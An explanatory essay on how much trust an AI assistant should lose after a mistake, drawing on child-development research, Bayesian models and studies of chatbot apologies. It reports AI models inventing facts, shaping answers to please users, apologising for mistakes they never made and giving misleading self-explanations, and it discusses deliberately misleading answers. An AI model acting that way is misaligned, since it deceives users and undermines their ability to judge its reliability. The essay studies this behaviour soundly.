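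Four-year-olds seemed to track how often each woman erred, either by taking a point off for every mistake or by comparing the proportions of right and wrong answers. Both women in a film named the same number of objects, so the two strategies always ranked them alike. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers proposed using informants who answer different numbers of questions. The children's preference for the more accurate woman was weakest in the film where she was right three times and the other woman once. They accepted her names for objects more often than chance, but chose to ask her only 53% of the time.

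The case that three-year-olds stop trusting people after one mistake is weaker than it first looks. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked about each woman separately, and whether she was good at answering. In one film, three-year-olds called the woman who made one mistake good 59% of the time. In the other, they called her good 71% of the time and her rival, who made three mistakes, good only 28% of the time. They also picked the better of these two women more often than chance when asked directly, a result the researchers said their theory could not explain. A child who thought one mistake made a person untrustworthy would not have answered this way.

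The groups were also small. When 20 three-year-olds split evenly between a woman who had made one mistake and a woman who had made four, the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% to 64%, so a modest preference is still possible. But the three-year-olds' overall scores differed significantly between the films in the first experiment, so perfect accuracy probably did matter to them.

Children also find it easier to count mistakes than to judge how large they are. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies of 374 children in which one informant was closer to the truth than the other. Four-year-olds picked the closer informant as better 49% of the time, about what guessing would produce, while five-year-olds did so 62% of the time and seven-year-olds 88%. A four-year-old might therefore treat a date that is off by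 ten years and one that is off by a century as equally wrong.

Pasquini and colleagues suggest that adults, too, may mistrust someone who was wrong without knowing why. Their example is Tony Blair, whose reputation for trustworthiness suffered badly when nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, even though it remained unclear whether he had misled the public or had relied on poor intelligence. But much of the lost trust may reflect the consequences of his claim, which were far greater than those of an ordinary mistake, such as getting the date of a canal wrong.

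### A single answer from each person

The children in these films saw each woman name four objects. In *Selective information seeking after a single encounter* (2010), Stanka Fitneva and Kristen Dunfield of Queen's University in Ontario gave participants only one answer from each person. Their three experiments tested four-year-olds, seven-year-olds and adults. According to Medical Xpress' *A single interaction affects the way a child seeks information, study finds* (2010), participants heard a question, and two people on a computer screen answered it, one correctly and one incorrectly. Participants then had a second question and could ask only one of the two.

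Adults and seven-year-olds always chose the person who had been right. The four-year-olds' choices depended on how the experimenter phrased the question. Fitneva and Dunfield took this to mean that children that age generally need more than one encounter before they change whom they ask. So by age seven, a single mistake is enough to decide whom a child asks next.

But a single mistake would be enough to decide the choice on the lenient view as well. Someone who treats every level of accuracy as equally likely for two strangers should estimate the accuracy of the one who was right at 0.67 and the one who was wrong at 0.33. Someone who began with a prior worth 100 answers, 90 of them right, should estimate 0.90 and 0.89. Both people should always ask the stranger who was right, if they have no other reason to choose. We therefore can't tell from the participants' unanimity whether the mistake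 reduced the informant's credit by half or by a hundredth.

The same limit applies to every forced choice between two informants, including Pasquini's films. Even an 80% to 20% preference in a group doesn't measure how much trust was lost, because it may reflect how many children noticed or remembered the mistakes. To measure that loss, researchers need to see how children respond when the informant who erred is the only one available.

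### Children with only one informant

Young children often go on believing an informant who has been wrong. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu, 2014) reports three experiments on naming objects with 182 three- and four-year-olds. When a previously inaccurate informant was alone, children systematically accepted the names she gave. When she and a newcomer with no record both offered names, children preferred the newcomer's. But when the newcomer was there and didn't volunteer a name, they accepted the inaccurate informant's name instead of asking the newcomer.

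This last result counts against the idea that one mistake is decisive in practice when people have an alternative source. The children ranked the alternative higher but didn't use it when that took a small effort. An adult with a second assistant open in another browser tab may well not use it either.

*Young Children's Reliance on Information From Inaccurate Informants* found a similar pattern in three further studies. Children were equally likely to extend a new word to other objects whether they had learned it from a previously inaccurate speaker or an accurate one, and they expected other people to share the inaccurate speaker's words. Toddlers can be even more credulous. In *The Development of Children's Information Gathering*, Fitneva, Lam and Dunfield cite work in which toddlers trusted a repeatedly mistaken informant over what they had seen themselves.

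Experiments with a single informant have not all had the same result. Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020), in *I don't believe what you said before*, used a single informant because children rarely hear two people give different names to one object in quick succession. They showed 48 children aged three and a half to six and a half a woman who called two unfamiliar objects a "lif" and a "wug". She then named three familiar objects, either all correctly or all wrongly. An experimenter then put the two unfamiliar objects and a new one in front of the child and asked for the lif or the wug. On the first such question, where guessing would give 33%, 80% of the children who had heard her name the familiar objects correctly chose the object she had taught them, compared with 57% of those who had heard her name them wrongly.

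The researchers then repeated the experiment with a different woman making the mistakes, and found no significant effect on what children had learned from the first woman, so hearing wrong names had not simply confused the children's memory. Children did discount what an inaccurate speaker had taught them, but only partly, even though she had been wrong all three times. Some children who chose her object may have remembered the scene without believing her.

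In Ronfard and Lane's sticker game, by contrast, only 26% of children followed Tracy after she made one mistake in the first round. The difference is probably due to the alternatives children had. A child who doubts Tracy can pick the other of the two cups, which must hold the sticker if she is wrong, but a child who doubts the name of a strange object has no other name to use. A name with a 30% chance of being right is better than none, so a child can reasonably accept it from someone they hardly trust.

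Children may have other reasons to go along with a bad informant. *Why Children Are Not Always Epistemically Vigilant* argues that taking someone's word can serve goals unrelated to learning the truth. Acceptance can also be provisional. In *The quest for truth*, nearly all of 144 children aged five to seven at first endorsed a surprising claim from a single speaker. They then had a chance to test it, and how they did so and whether they still believed the claim afterwards depended on whether the speaker had a local or a foreign accent.

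These studies measure reliance more than trust, so they can't show that the children had forgiven the mistakes. But they do remove the main behavioural support for the strict view. The children passed over an informant when a better one was speaking but believed her when she was alone, so they had not rejected her as a source.

### How good the good type is

The calculation with two types is still valid, but whether it applies to an AI assistant depends on its inputs. Trust fell from 0.91 to 0.64 because the user initially thought it 80% likely that the assistant was wrong only once in a hundred answers. That belief is hard to defend for the wide mix of questions people ask AI assistants. All current assistants make factual mistakes, and the companies that sell them warn users about this.

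Suppose instead that the good type is right 95% of the time and the poor type 75%, with the same 80% and 20% chances. Trust again starts at 0.91, but one mistake now lowers it only to 0.84, because the poor type is five times as likely as the good type to make a mistake, rather than 40 times. A user who believes in types can therefore end up very close to the Beta user's 0.83.

The result also depends on the accuracy assumed for the poor type. If a user is trying an unknown product and thinks its accuracy could be as low as 60%, the same calculation, with 95% for the good type, lowers trust from 0.88 to 0.72. This substantial loss is fair for a product with no record. It is much harder to justify for a well-known assistant that the user has already tested, because the testing should have nearly ruled out the poor type.

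The argument also holds only if the informant's type stays the same. As Ronfard and Lane point out, people "are not uniformly reliable or unreliable", and their reliability is likely to fluctuate over time. Reliability also varies in a product that passes some questions to a strong model and others to a weak one. If it sends each question to the 99% model with a probability of 80%, and to the 60% model otherwise, a mistake is good evidence that the weak model gave that answer. But the next question is routed independently, so a user who knows these figures should still give the next answer a 0.91 probability of being correct.

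## The view that the cause of the mistake decides

On the causal view, a mistake counts against an informant only to the extent that its cause is likely to recur. If a product picks a model at random for each question, its user need not trust the product less after one mistake, because a different model may answer the next question. The same reasoning applies to people. *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009) gives the example of a neighbour who misidentifies a gardener's pest after hearing only a brief account of the damage. Dismissing the neighbour would be unfair, and the gardener might miss her good advice once she had all the facts.

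### What an excuse is worth

Suppose competent sources get 5% of questions wrong and incompetent ones 40%, and a user thinks a source is 90% likely to be competent. A mistake is 1/8 as likely from a competent source as from an incompetent one (0.05/0.40). Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of competence by this likelihood ratio, so one mistake lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:8, and the probability of competence from 0.90 to 0.53.

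Now suppose the source lacked the facts it needed, and that without them either kind of source would be wrong 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.90, or 1, so the probability of competence stays at 0.90.

The user should still expect a wrong answer if the facts are missing again. Trust in the next answer depends on the conditions as well as the source, so the user needs to know whether the cause of the mistake will last. That is a separate question from who was at fault. A tired expert is at fault for a slip that may never happen again, while a broken search tool is not the fault of the model that uses it but will keep producing wrong answers until someone repairs it.

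Often the user does not know the cause. Suppose the facts are missing for one question in ten, and the user can't tell which. Competent sources then get 13.5% of all questions wrong and incompetent ones 45%, and one mistake lowers the probability of competence only to 0.73. The possibility that facts were missing helps the source this much because missing facts, though uncommon, cause more than half of the mistakes the user should expect. But this explanation becomes less plausible with each mistake, because a competent source will rarely be that unlucky. A second mistake lowers the probability of competence to 0.45 and a third to 0.20.

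### A puppet that lacked the information

Nurmsoo and Robinson tested whether young children make such allowances. In their study, 67 children aged three to five played a game with a monkey puppet. The players took turns saying which of two toys the experimenter had put in a tunnel. The toys differed only in colour or only in hardness, and a player could either look at the toy or feel it. A player who felt the toy could not know its colour but still had to guess.

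The puppet was wrong three times in a row. For about half the children, it had used the wrong sense, for instance by feeling a toy when the question was about colour. For the others, it had used the right sense and still named the wrong toy. In two more rounds, the child had to guess using the wrong sense, and the puppet then used the right one and contradicted the child. The experimenter then asked the child for a final answer.

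Of the 35 children whose puppet had an excuse, 25 believed the puppet both times. Only 11 of the other 32 did, and as a group those 32 behaved much as if they had ignored the puppet and guessed. The experiment had no puppet with a good record, so we can't tell whether the children excused the mistakes completely or only in part.

The same researchers had found the opposite a year earlier, in children aged three to seven. A speaker misnamed familiar objects while wearing a blindfold, then took it off and named an unfamiliar object. When a second speaker had named the familiar objects correctly, children preferred that speaker's name for the new one. Even a child who fully excused the blindfolded speaker's mistakes could sensibly do this, because only the second speaker had shown any knowledge. But when the second speaker had also been wrong, without a blindfold, the children had no preference,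 although they understood why the blindfolded speaker had made mistakes.

Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about words, which they will use repeatedly, than about a toy in a tunnel. The naming task may also lack the social cues that lead children to think about what a speaker knows. Either way, children of this age can take the cause of a mistake into account but don't always do so.

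### Six wrong answers from someone who had looked

An informant who has just seen the right answer has no such excuse. In Ronfard and Lane's 2019 follow-up to the sticker game, Tracy looked into both cups and named the wrong one six times in a row. The participants were 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults.

At the end, nearly all the adults thought she had named the wrong cup on purpose, while about half of the children thought it was a mistake. The adults rated her "a little nice" at first and slightly mean after her second false report. They also thought she was smarter after the first false report than before it, perhaps because they felt tricked. The children lowered their rating from "very nice" to "a little nice" after the first false report and then hardly changed it.

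Yet the children were quicker to stop following her. After one false report, most chose the other cup, while the adults split about evenly and clearly turned against her only after three. The children may have paid attention mainly to where the stickers were, while the adults waited for a pattern that ruled out an accident. Ronfard and Lane instead suggest that adults expect even a poor informant to be right sometimes, and so need more evidence that someone is always wrong. The researchers asked about intent only after the sixth round, so the study doesn't show what adults thought had caused the first mistake.

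In this game, the best response to Tracy depends on why she is wrong. A player who thinks she is guessing should ignore her, but one who thinks she is lying should choose the other cup and will find the sticker every time. Half the participants heard her apologise after each round but, as in the earlier study, the apologies did not affect how often children or adults followed her.

### Finding the cause of an AI's mistake

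A user can't see inside an AI assistant, but can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing and asking again.

| Cause | What the user can try | Where the mistake is likely to recur |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or outdated information | Supply the document, or turn on web search | Recent or obscure matters |
| Misread question | Rephrase it, or add or remove context | Questions with similar wording |
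| Invented fact | Look up the source the assistant names | Wherever it lacks the facts and answers anyway |
| Chance slip | Ask again in a fresh conversation | Occasionally, on any question |
| Answer shaped to please | Ask again while hinting at the opposite view | Wherever the user's wishes are plain |

The fresh conversation is the best test to start with. Giving the model a document that contains the answer would correct almost any mistake, so the correction can't by itself show that missing information was the cause. Asking again in the same conversation is also a poor test, because the model then works from text that includes its first answer and the user's objection.

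In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal one. Over repeated fresh sessions, with the order varied, Claude Fable 5 matched that answer to the wrong writer 3 times out of 36, and DeepSeek V4 did so 38 times out of 42. A user who had seen each model make this mistake once would have had the same evidence against both. Asking each model once more would usually have distinguished them, because DeepSeek was about 11 times as likely to repeat the mistake.

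Changing the context also helped locate the problem, though only for some models. When Lee added a sentence about how writers adapt their style to their audience, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 63% to 84%, but the three weakest models did not detectably improve. Telling the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. A well-meant detail from the user can therefore cause a mistake, and removing it is as useful a test as adding more. Lee used only three texts on one topic, and the percentages would differ for other questions.

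Asking the same question in fresh conversations can also help to identify invented answers. If an assistant gives a different wrong date for a treaty each time, it probably has no settled date and is making one up. If it always gives the same wrong date, it more likely picked up the error in training. If it dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 every time, that would suggest a lasting confusion, whereas giving the correct year, 1869, in nine tries out of ten would suggest that the mistake was a slip.

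Missing information excuses an assistant less than it excused the puppet, because the game required the puppet to guess, whereas an assistant can say that it doesn't know. In Lee's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, sometimes pointing out that nobody can reliably tell a writer's age from an anonymous sample. DeepSeek V4 never declined. When an assistant invents a fact it lacks, the user can excuse its ignorance but should expect it to invent other missing facts too.

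Answers shaped to please the user are fairly easy to detect, because they change when the user hints at a different preference. Deliberately misleading answers are much harder to detect, because an assistant that consistently misled people about a subject would give the same wrong answer in every new conversation, and so would one that had learned something false. Checking an outside source would show that the answer was wrong, but not whether the assistant was misleading people or was itself mistaken.

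Asking the assistant how sure it is is of limited help. Three of Lee's six models reported higher confidence when they were wrong, and only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when right, by a small margin. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* still recommends asking, on the grounds that an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer can't be trusted. On Lee's task, that advice would have been misleading for three of the models, because they were less confident when they were right.

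### Apologies and explanations

It is easier to complain to the assistant and read its explanation. But the explanation is evidence of a particular cause only if the assistant would have been less likely to give it if the mistake had a different cause.

AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes an informal test of this. In a new conversation, the blogger asked ChatGPT to apologise for having recommended a giraffe as chief executive of a startup. It had never done so, but it expressed regret for relying on "superficial traits" such as a commanding physical presence. It also apologised for bad advice it hadn't given about when to plant radishes, and explained that it had used timing more suited to tomatoes or beans. Most gardeners would have found that explanation convincing. If an assistant will explain a mistake whether or not it made one, the likelihood ratio of its explanation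 is close to 1.

The philosophical paper *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots' apologies are worthless because chatbots echo what people say and are not the kind of moral agent that can apologise. That may be right about apologies, but it doesn't settle the value of explanations. A printer is not a moral agent either, but its error codes are informative because it shows different codes for different faults.

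Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, studied which apologies people prefer. They showed 162 participants conversations in which a chatbot got a restaurant booking time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry" before the correction, an empathic one focused on the trouble the mistake had caused, and an explanatory one gave a reason for the mistake.

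People preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the booking, but empathic ones for the biased career advice. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant. About 12% of those who rejected an explanation said it made excuses or shifted blame.

The participants' expectations fit the causal view better than their preferences among apologies do. They were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented citation or the biased advice, although the three mistakes did not differ significantly in how angry participants said they would be or whether they would stop using the chatbot. The booking mistake was explained as an overlooked time-zone difference, a specific cause that a user can guard against. The invented citation was explained by the chatbot generating text from patterns in its training data without checking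 it. This is also true of many of its other answers, so anyone who believes the explanation has a reason to trust those answers less. However, participants were imagining mistakes that happened to a fictional user, and they may react differently to mistakes that affect them.

Experiments on trust after an apology have produced conflicting results about whether an AI should accept the blame. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of two experiments in the journal *AI & Society*, describes participants who judged weight or attractiveness from pictures with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made an obvious error, and in some versions apologised. The weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human. A simple apology from the AI did not repair reliance or confidence. In the weight task,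 reliance on the AI recovered more when it blamed outside factors in its apology than when it admitted its own limitations.

The explanation that accepted blame was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the picture. The one that shifted blame was that the information people had given the AI included no similar pictures. Both problems would last until someone improved the tool, so the two explanations gave participants equal reason to trust the next estimate. Participants seem to have responded to who was at fault when they should have asked whether the problem would persist.

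In an earlier experiment with 37 people, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* found the reverse. Participants thought agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The agent's appearance may account for some of the conflict. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* used an investment game with 193 participants and found that human-like agents did better by accepting blame and machine-like agents by shifting it. Results for robots are also mixed. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it didn't and one in which it damaged it.

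Wording can change trust even when the evidence about accuracy is the same. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) compared ways of responding to a mistake while keeping the AI's accuracy identical, and found that denial was the least effective at restoring trust. Denying an obvious mistake might reasonably reduce trust, since it suggests that the system can't recognise its errors. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), an overview of work on robots, apologies and explanations become less effective as mistakes accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler response that fails.

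A correction that the assistant makes without prompting is better evidence than an apology it gives when asked, because it shows that the assistant can sometimes find its own mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot that corrected itself with versions in which a webpage or another chatbot made the correction. All the corrections changed participants' beliefs equally well, but the original chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, but it was better evidence that the chatbot could catch errors. Even then, one correction doesn't show how many other errors it missed.

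### Can a model explain its own mistakes?

An assistant's account of its reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

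gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some knowledge of itself that other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observer models made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

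This is modest evidence in favour of self-explanations, and it applies to answers the model had actually given to two-option questions. In the giraffe case, the model apologised for an answer it had never given, and its account of the mistake came entirely from the user's complaint. A complaint about a real mistake falls between these cases, because the model can examine its wrong answer but the complaint may suggest what the explanation should be.

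An explanation can also be correct without being reassuring. At the end of most sessions, Lee told the models the writers' true ages and asked them to explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate model when it saw the answers without added context, at 23%, and the most confident, at 88%. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own mistakes does not indicate how well it judges. The sessions were separate, so DeepSeek could not learn from its explanations. Its diagnosis may well have been right, since it usually attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult. If so, the cause it identified was still present in the next session, and a user who accepted the explanation should have trusted DeepSeek less on this task.

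A user can test an assistant's explanation of its mistake. If the assistant says it confused the start of digging at Suez with the opening of the canal, the user can ask in a new conversation when the Panama Canal opened. An answer of 1881, when digging began there, would support the explanation, and the correct answer, 1914, would count somewhat against it.

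## Whether distrust should spread from one subject to another

An assistant that confuses the date digging began on the Suez Canal with the date the canal opened may well make the same mistake about the Panama Canal. It is harder to say whether the user should also trust it less with a tax form. Domain-specific discounting means lowering trust only on the subject or task in which the mistake occurred, while domain-general discounting means lowering it on all subjects.

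The argument for limiting distrust to the subject of the mistake is that skills differ by subject. A good doctor may know nothing about cars, and a patient who ignored the doctor's medical advice because of a foolish remark about a gearbox would lose a good source for no reason. The best-known argument for letting distrust spread to other subjects comes from the law.

### False in one thing, false in everything

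The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything." In its strict form, a court that catches a witness in one falsehood rejects all of the witness's testimony. Few courts now go that far. Judges in many American states tell jurors that if a witness deliberately lied about something important, they may disregard the rest of the testimony or accept whatever parts they believe. India's Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to treat the maxim as a rule of law and expects judges to separate the true parts of a witness's evidence from the false. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard American treatise on evidence, thought the maxim worthless.

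Even where courts still use it, the maxim mainly concerns lies. A witness who lies under oath about one day may well lie about the next, because the same motive probably applies to both. An honest mistake about a car's speed gives no such reason to doubt the rest of the testimony. The maxim therefore works best for faults that carry over between subjects. Among the causes of AI mistakes, the closest match is a tendency to shape answers to please the user. An assistant that praises a weak essay because its writer hopes for praise may approve a doubtful tax deduction for the same reason. Mixing up two dates in the history of a canal is much weaker evidence that its tax advice is unreliable.

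The novelist Michael Crichton applied the same idea to newspapers in a 2002 talk, *Why Speculate?* He described a reader who finds an article on a familiar subject full of errors, then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it. He pointed out that people soon discount everything said by an acquaintance who keeps exaggerating, and he also cited the legal maxim.

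Crichton's argument applies with some force to AI assistants, because people can catch mistakes only where they already know something or can look it up. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant 50 questions about nursing and 50 about pensions, and it gets five wrong in each subject. The nurse may notice all five mistakes about nursing and none of those about pensions, so the nursing mistakes are their only evidence of how often the assistant goes wrong. If the nurse lowered their trust only on nursing, they would trust the assistant more on pensions, where they are less able to catch its mistakes.

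That evidence is not a fair sample, though, because people tend to ask harder questions about their own field. The assistant may do better on a beginner's questions about pensions than on a nurse's questions about nursing. In Crichton's example, different journalists write the science page and the foreign news, so a bad article on physics is limited evidence about the foreign reporting. That weakness doesn't carry over to AI when one model writes both of the nurse's answers, although the model may have learned from much better text on one subject than on the other.

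### The correlation rule

The disagreement turns on one quantity, the correlation r between an assistant's accuracy in one subject and its accuracy in another, as far as the user can tell. If r is 0, learning how good the assistant is at history tells the user nothing about how good it is at tax. If r is 1, it tells them everything. The best straight-line prediction is:

change in trust on tax = r × (spread on tax / spread on history) × change in trust on history

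The spread is the standard deviation of the user's belief about the assistant's accuracy in that subject, which measures how unsure the user is. When the two spreads are equal, a 10-point drop in the user's estimate of accuracy in one subject should lower the estimate for the other by 10r points. Domain-specific discounting is then correct if r is 0, and domain-general discounting is correct if r is 1.

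With a prior worth ten answers, the Suez mistake lowered trust on history from 0.90 to 0.82. Trust on tax should then fall by about four points if r is 0.5, and by less than two if r is 0.2. With a prior worth 100 answers, the mistake lowered trust on history by only one point, so trust on tax should barely change, whatever r is. The dispute over whether distrust should spread therefore matters most to people who have little experience with their assistant.

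It helps to think of accuracy in each subject as the sum of two parts, a general part that is the same for all subjects and a part specific to the subject. If these vary independently, and by the same amounts in each subject, then

r = variance of the general part / (variance of the general part + variance of the specific part)

A mistake in history lowers the user's estimate of both parts, but only the fall in the general part affects tax.

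By the same rule, if a mistake about history lowers trust in the AI's answers about tax, a correct answer about history should raise it. The two effects needn't be the same size, but someone who lets distrust but never trust spread between two subjects is using two different values of r.

Once a user has checked many of the AI's tax answers, a mistake in history should have little effect on their trust in it on tax. Suppose the correlation r is 0.5, the user is equally uncertain about both subjects, and their beliefs are normally distributed. Before any checking, a 10-point fall in trust on history should lower trust on tax by 5 points. If the user has first checked enough tax answers to remove nine tenths of the variance in their belief about tax, the same fall should lower trust on tax by only 0.6 points.

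### A woman who called dogs cats

Young children seem to let distrust spread further than trust. Koenig and Jaswal's *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence* (2011) reports two studies, each with 32 children aged three and four. In the first, an experimenter introduced two women and said one was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. The children then watched both women comment on pictures of four dogs. The expert named breeds, such as "Basenji", while the other woman made true remarks that needed no expertise, such as "That's a brown dog".

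Half the children then saw pictures of new dogs, and half saw unfamiliar man-made objects. As in other two-informant experiments, they chose which woman to ask and whose invented name to accept.

In the second study, the experimenter said that one woman knew less about dogs than anyone else. That woman then called each dog a cat ("That's a Basenji cat"), while the other woman made only remarks that couldn't be right or wrong, such as "That's a nice one". The tests were the same as before. The table shows how often children chose the woman who seemed the better informant on dogs. Guessing would give 50%.

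| Choice of informant | New dogs | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Dog expert over the less expert woman | 64% | 44% |
| Neutral woman over the one who called dogs cats | 65% | 67% |

The children trusted the expert more on dogs but not on artifacts. They avoided the incompetent woman on both. Koenig and Jaswal call the second pattern a "pitchfork effect", the opposite of a halo effect, and connect it with research showing that bad information about a person usually affects judgments of them more than good information does.

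The evidence for this asymmetry is thin. The researchers analysed only the children who correctly identified, both times they were asked, which woman knew more, or less, about dogs. That left 26 children in the first study and 27 in the second, or between 12 and 14 for each percentage in the table. With 14 children, the 95% confidence interval around the 44% runs from about 31% to 57%, so a small halo effect is possible. The difference between the two studies was only just statistically significant. The incompetent woman also made four mistakes, and the experimenter had already told the children that she was ignorant, so the study doesn't show how far distrust would spread after a single mistake.

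The children also had a good reason to treat the two women differently. Knowing the names of rare breeds is a specialised skill, and someone who lacks it may still name objects correctly. Calling a dog a cat is a mistake that even a three-year-old would notice, and it may suggest a general problem with naming things. The test with artifacts also involved naming, so a child who thought that r was low for expertise and high for basic naming errors would have behaved as these children did, with no bias towards bad news. Koenig and Jaswal reply that the errors were confined to dogs and were fairly plausible, since dogs and cats are related categories. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing whether the same children would still avoid the woman who made the errors on something that has little to do with words, such as fixing a toy.

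### Traits or a general impression

In *Children's selective trust decisions*, Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018) tested whether children's trust carries over between more distant areas, knowledge and physical strength. They showed 75 four- and five-year-olds videos of puppets. In one pair, one puppet gave precise names for pictures, such as "ski jacket", and the other gave wrong ones, such as "pullover". In another pair, one puppet lifted heavy things, such as a sack of potatoes, and the other failed to lift a cup. After each pair, the children said which puppet would know the name of an unfamiliar object and which would be good at a task that needed strength, such as lifting a brick.

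They preferred the competent puppet for every task. They chose the strong puppet to name objects and the knowledgeable puppet to lift things, although the preference was weaker when the skill was irrelevant.

When the researchers then paired the strong puppet with the knowledgeable one, the children mostly chose the strong puppet for lifting and the knowledgeable puppet for names. The 46 children who could later say which puppet was strong and which was smart chose sensibly, while the other 29 chose at chance level. A 2015 study by Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy had similarly found that only children who understood the relevant traits picked the right helper for each task.

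Hermes and colleagues conclude that children can reason about specific traits, but fall back on a general impression of who is better whenever that gives a clear answer. That impression is enough to choose between a strong puppet and a weak one, but not between two impressive puppets, so the children then have to think about what each is good at. In their review *The Development of Selective Trust*, Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) argue more generally that two kinds of mental process produce children's selective trust.

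The correlation rule allows a simpler reading of the first result. When a child has to choose between two puppets and knows nothing else about them, any positive r, even 0.01, is enough to favour the competent one. The researchers partly addressed this by giving half the children the option of answering "both". These children gave noncommittal answers to about 3.6 of 12 questions, compared with 0.7 for the others. If they had thought r was close to zero, they should have given these answers especially often when the puppets' skills were irrelevant to the task, but they didn't.

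### One assistant, three tasks

To measure how much distrust spreads, researchers need people to report their trust as a number. Biswas and colleagues asked for such numbers when they measured how firmly 240 American adults held their beliefs about an AI. Each participant used what appeared to be the same AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan one-day trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied from person to person.

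Each task had ten questions. For each one, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also rated how likely the AI was to be right next time, from 0 to 100.

In the main analysis, a belief about the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher on the next. In a simpler analysis, the increase was 4.3 points. People who thought the AI more accurate were also more likely to let it answer.

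The researchers treat the carry-over between tasks as irrational. Their benchmark is a user whose belief at the end of one task has no effect on the next, which is correct only if r is zero. Participants saw one AI doing all three jobs, and had no reason to think that its skill at grammar was unrelated to its skill at planning a trip. If they thought r was about 0.3 or 0.4 and were equally unsure about each task, their behavior almost exactly matched the correlation rule. The carry-over alone therefore doesn't show that they reasoned badly, although they may not have reasoned this way.

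The carry-over also probably did not come entirely from what people saw the AI do. People who are more optimistic about machines will report high beliefs at the end of one task and the start of the next, even if nothing spreads between the tasks. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general tendency to trust automation started with beliefs about 8 points higher. To test whether personal differences explained the carry-over, the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and for how much people enjoy thinking, and the estimate hardly changed. But they did not adjust for the tendency to trust automation, which was the best predictor of starting beliefs.

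A stricter analysis in the paper's appendix compares each person only with themselves, which removes every stable difference between people. The carry-over then falls from 3.0 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This method probably overcorrects, because each person contributed only two starting beliefs, one for the second task and one for the third. Someone who started the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to finish it with a high one too, but their starting belief would have less room to rise from the second task to the third. This pushes the estimate down even when trust does spread.

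The order of the tasks gives a cleaner test because the researchers assigned it at random, so it was unrelated to anyone's personality. When the AI was 10 points more accurate on one task, people's starting belief about its accuracy on the next rose by 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right would therefore begin the next task trusting it about 5 points more than someone who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. So some trust did spread because of what people saw. If the two tasks had left beliefs 30 points apart, half the true difference in accuracy, people would have carried over about 1.8 of every 10 points to the next task.

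Even taken at face value, the carry-over isn't an overreaction. Suppose the AI's mistakes on one task should lower trust by 10 points. Participants updated at only about half the Bayesian rate, so they would lower it by 5, and then lower their trust on the next task by 1.5 to 2 points. If r were 0.5, trust on the next task should fall by 5 points. Participants would have lowered it too little, mainly because they reacted too little to the mistakes on the first task.

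### How closely an AI's skills are linked

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers give to many models, provide some evidence about r for real AI systems. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models across a set of common benchmarks. If every pair of those benchmarks were equally correlated, r would be a little under 0.8.

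But a user should not put that figure directly into the rule. Much of the correlation arises because the models compared range from small ones that fail at almost everything to large ones that do well at almost everything. A person who uses a leading assistant already knows it is not one of the small, weak ones.

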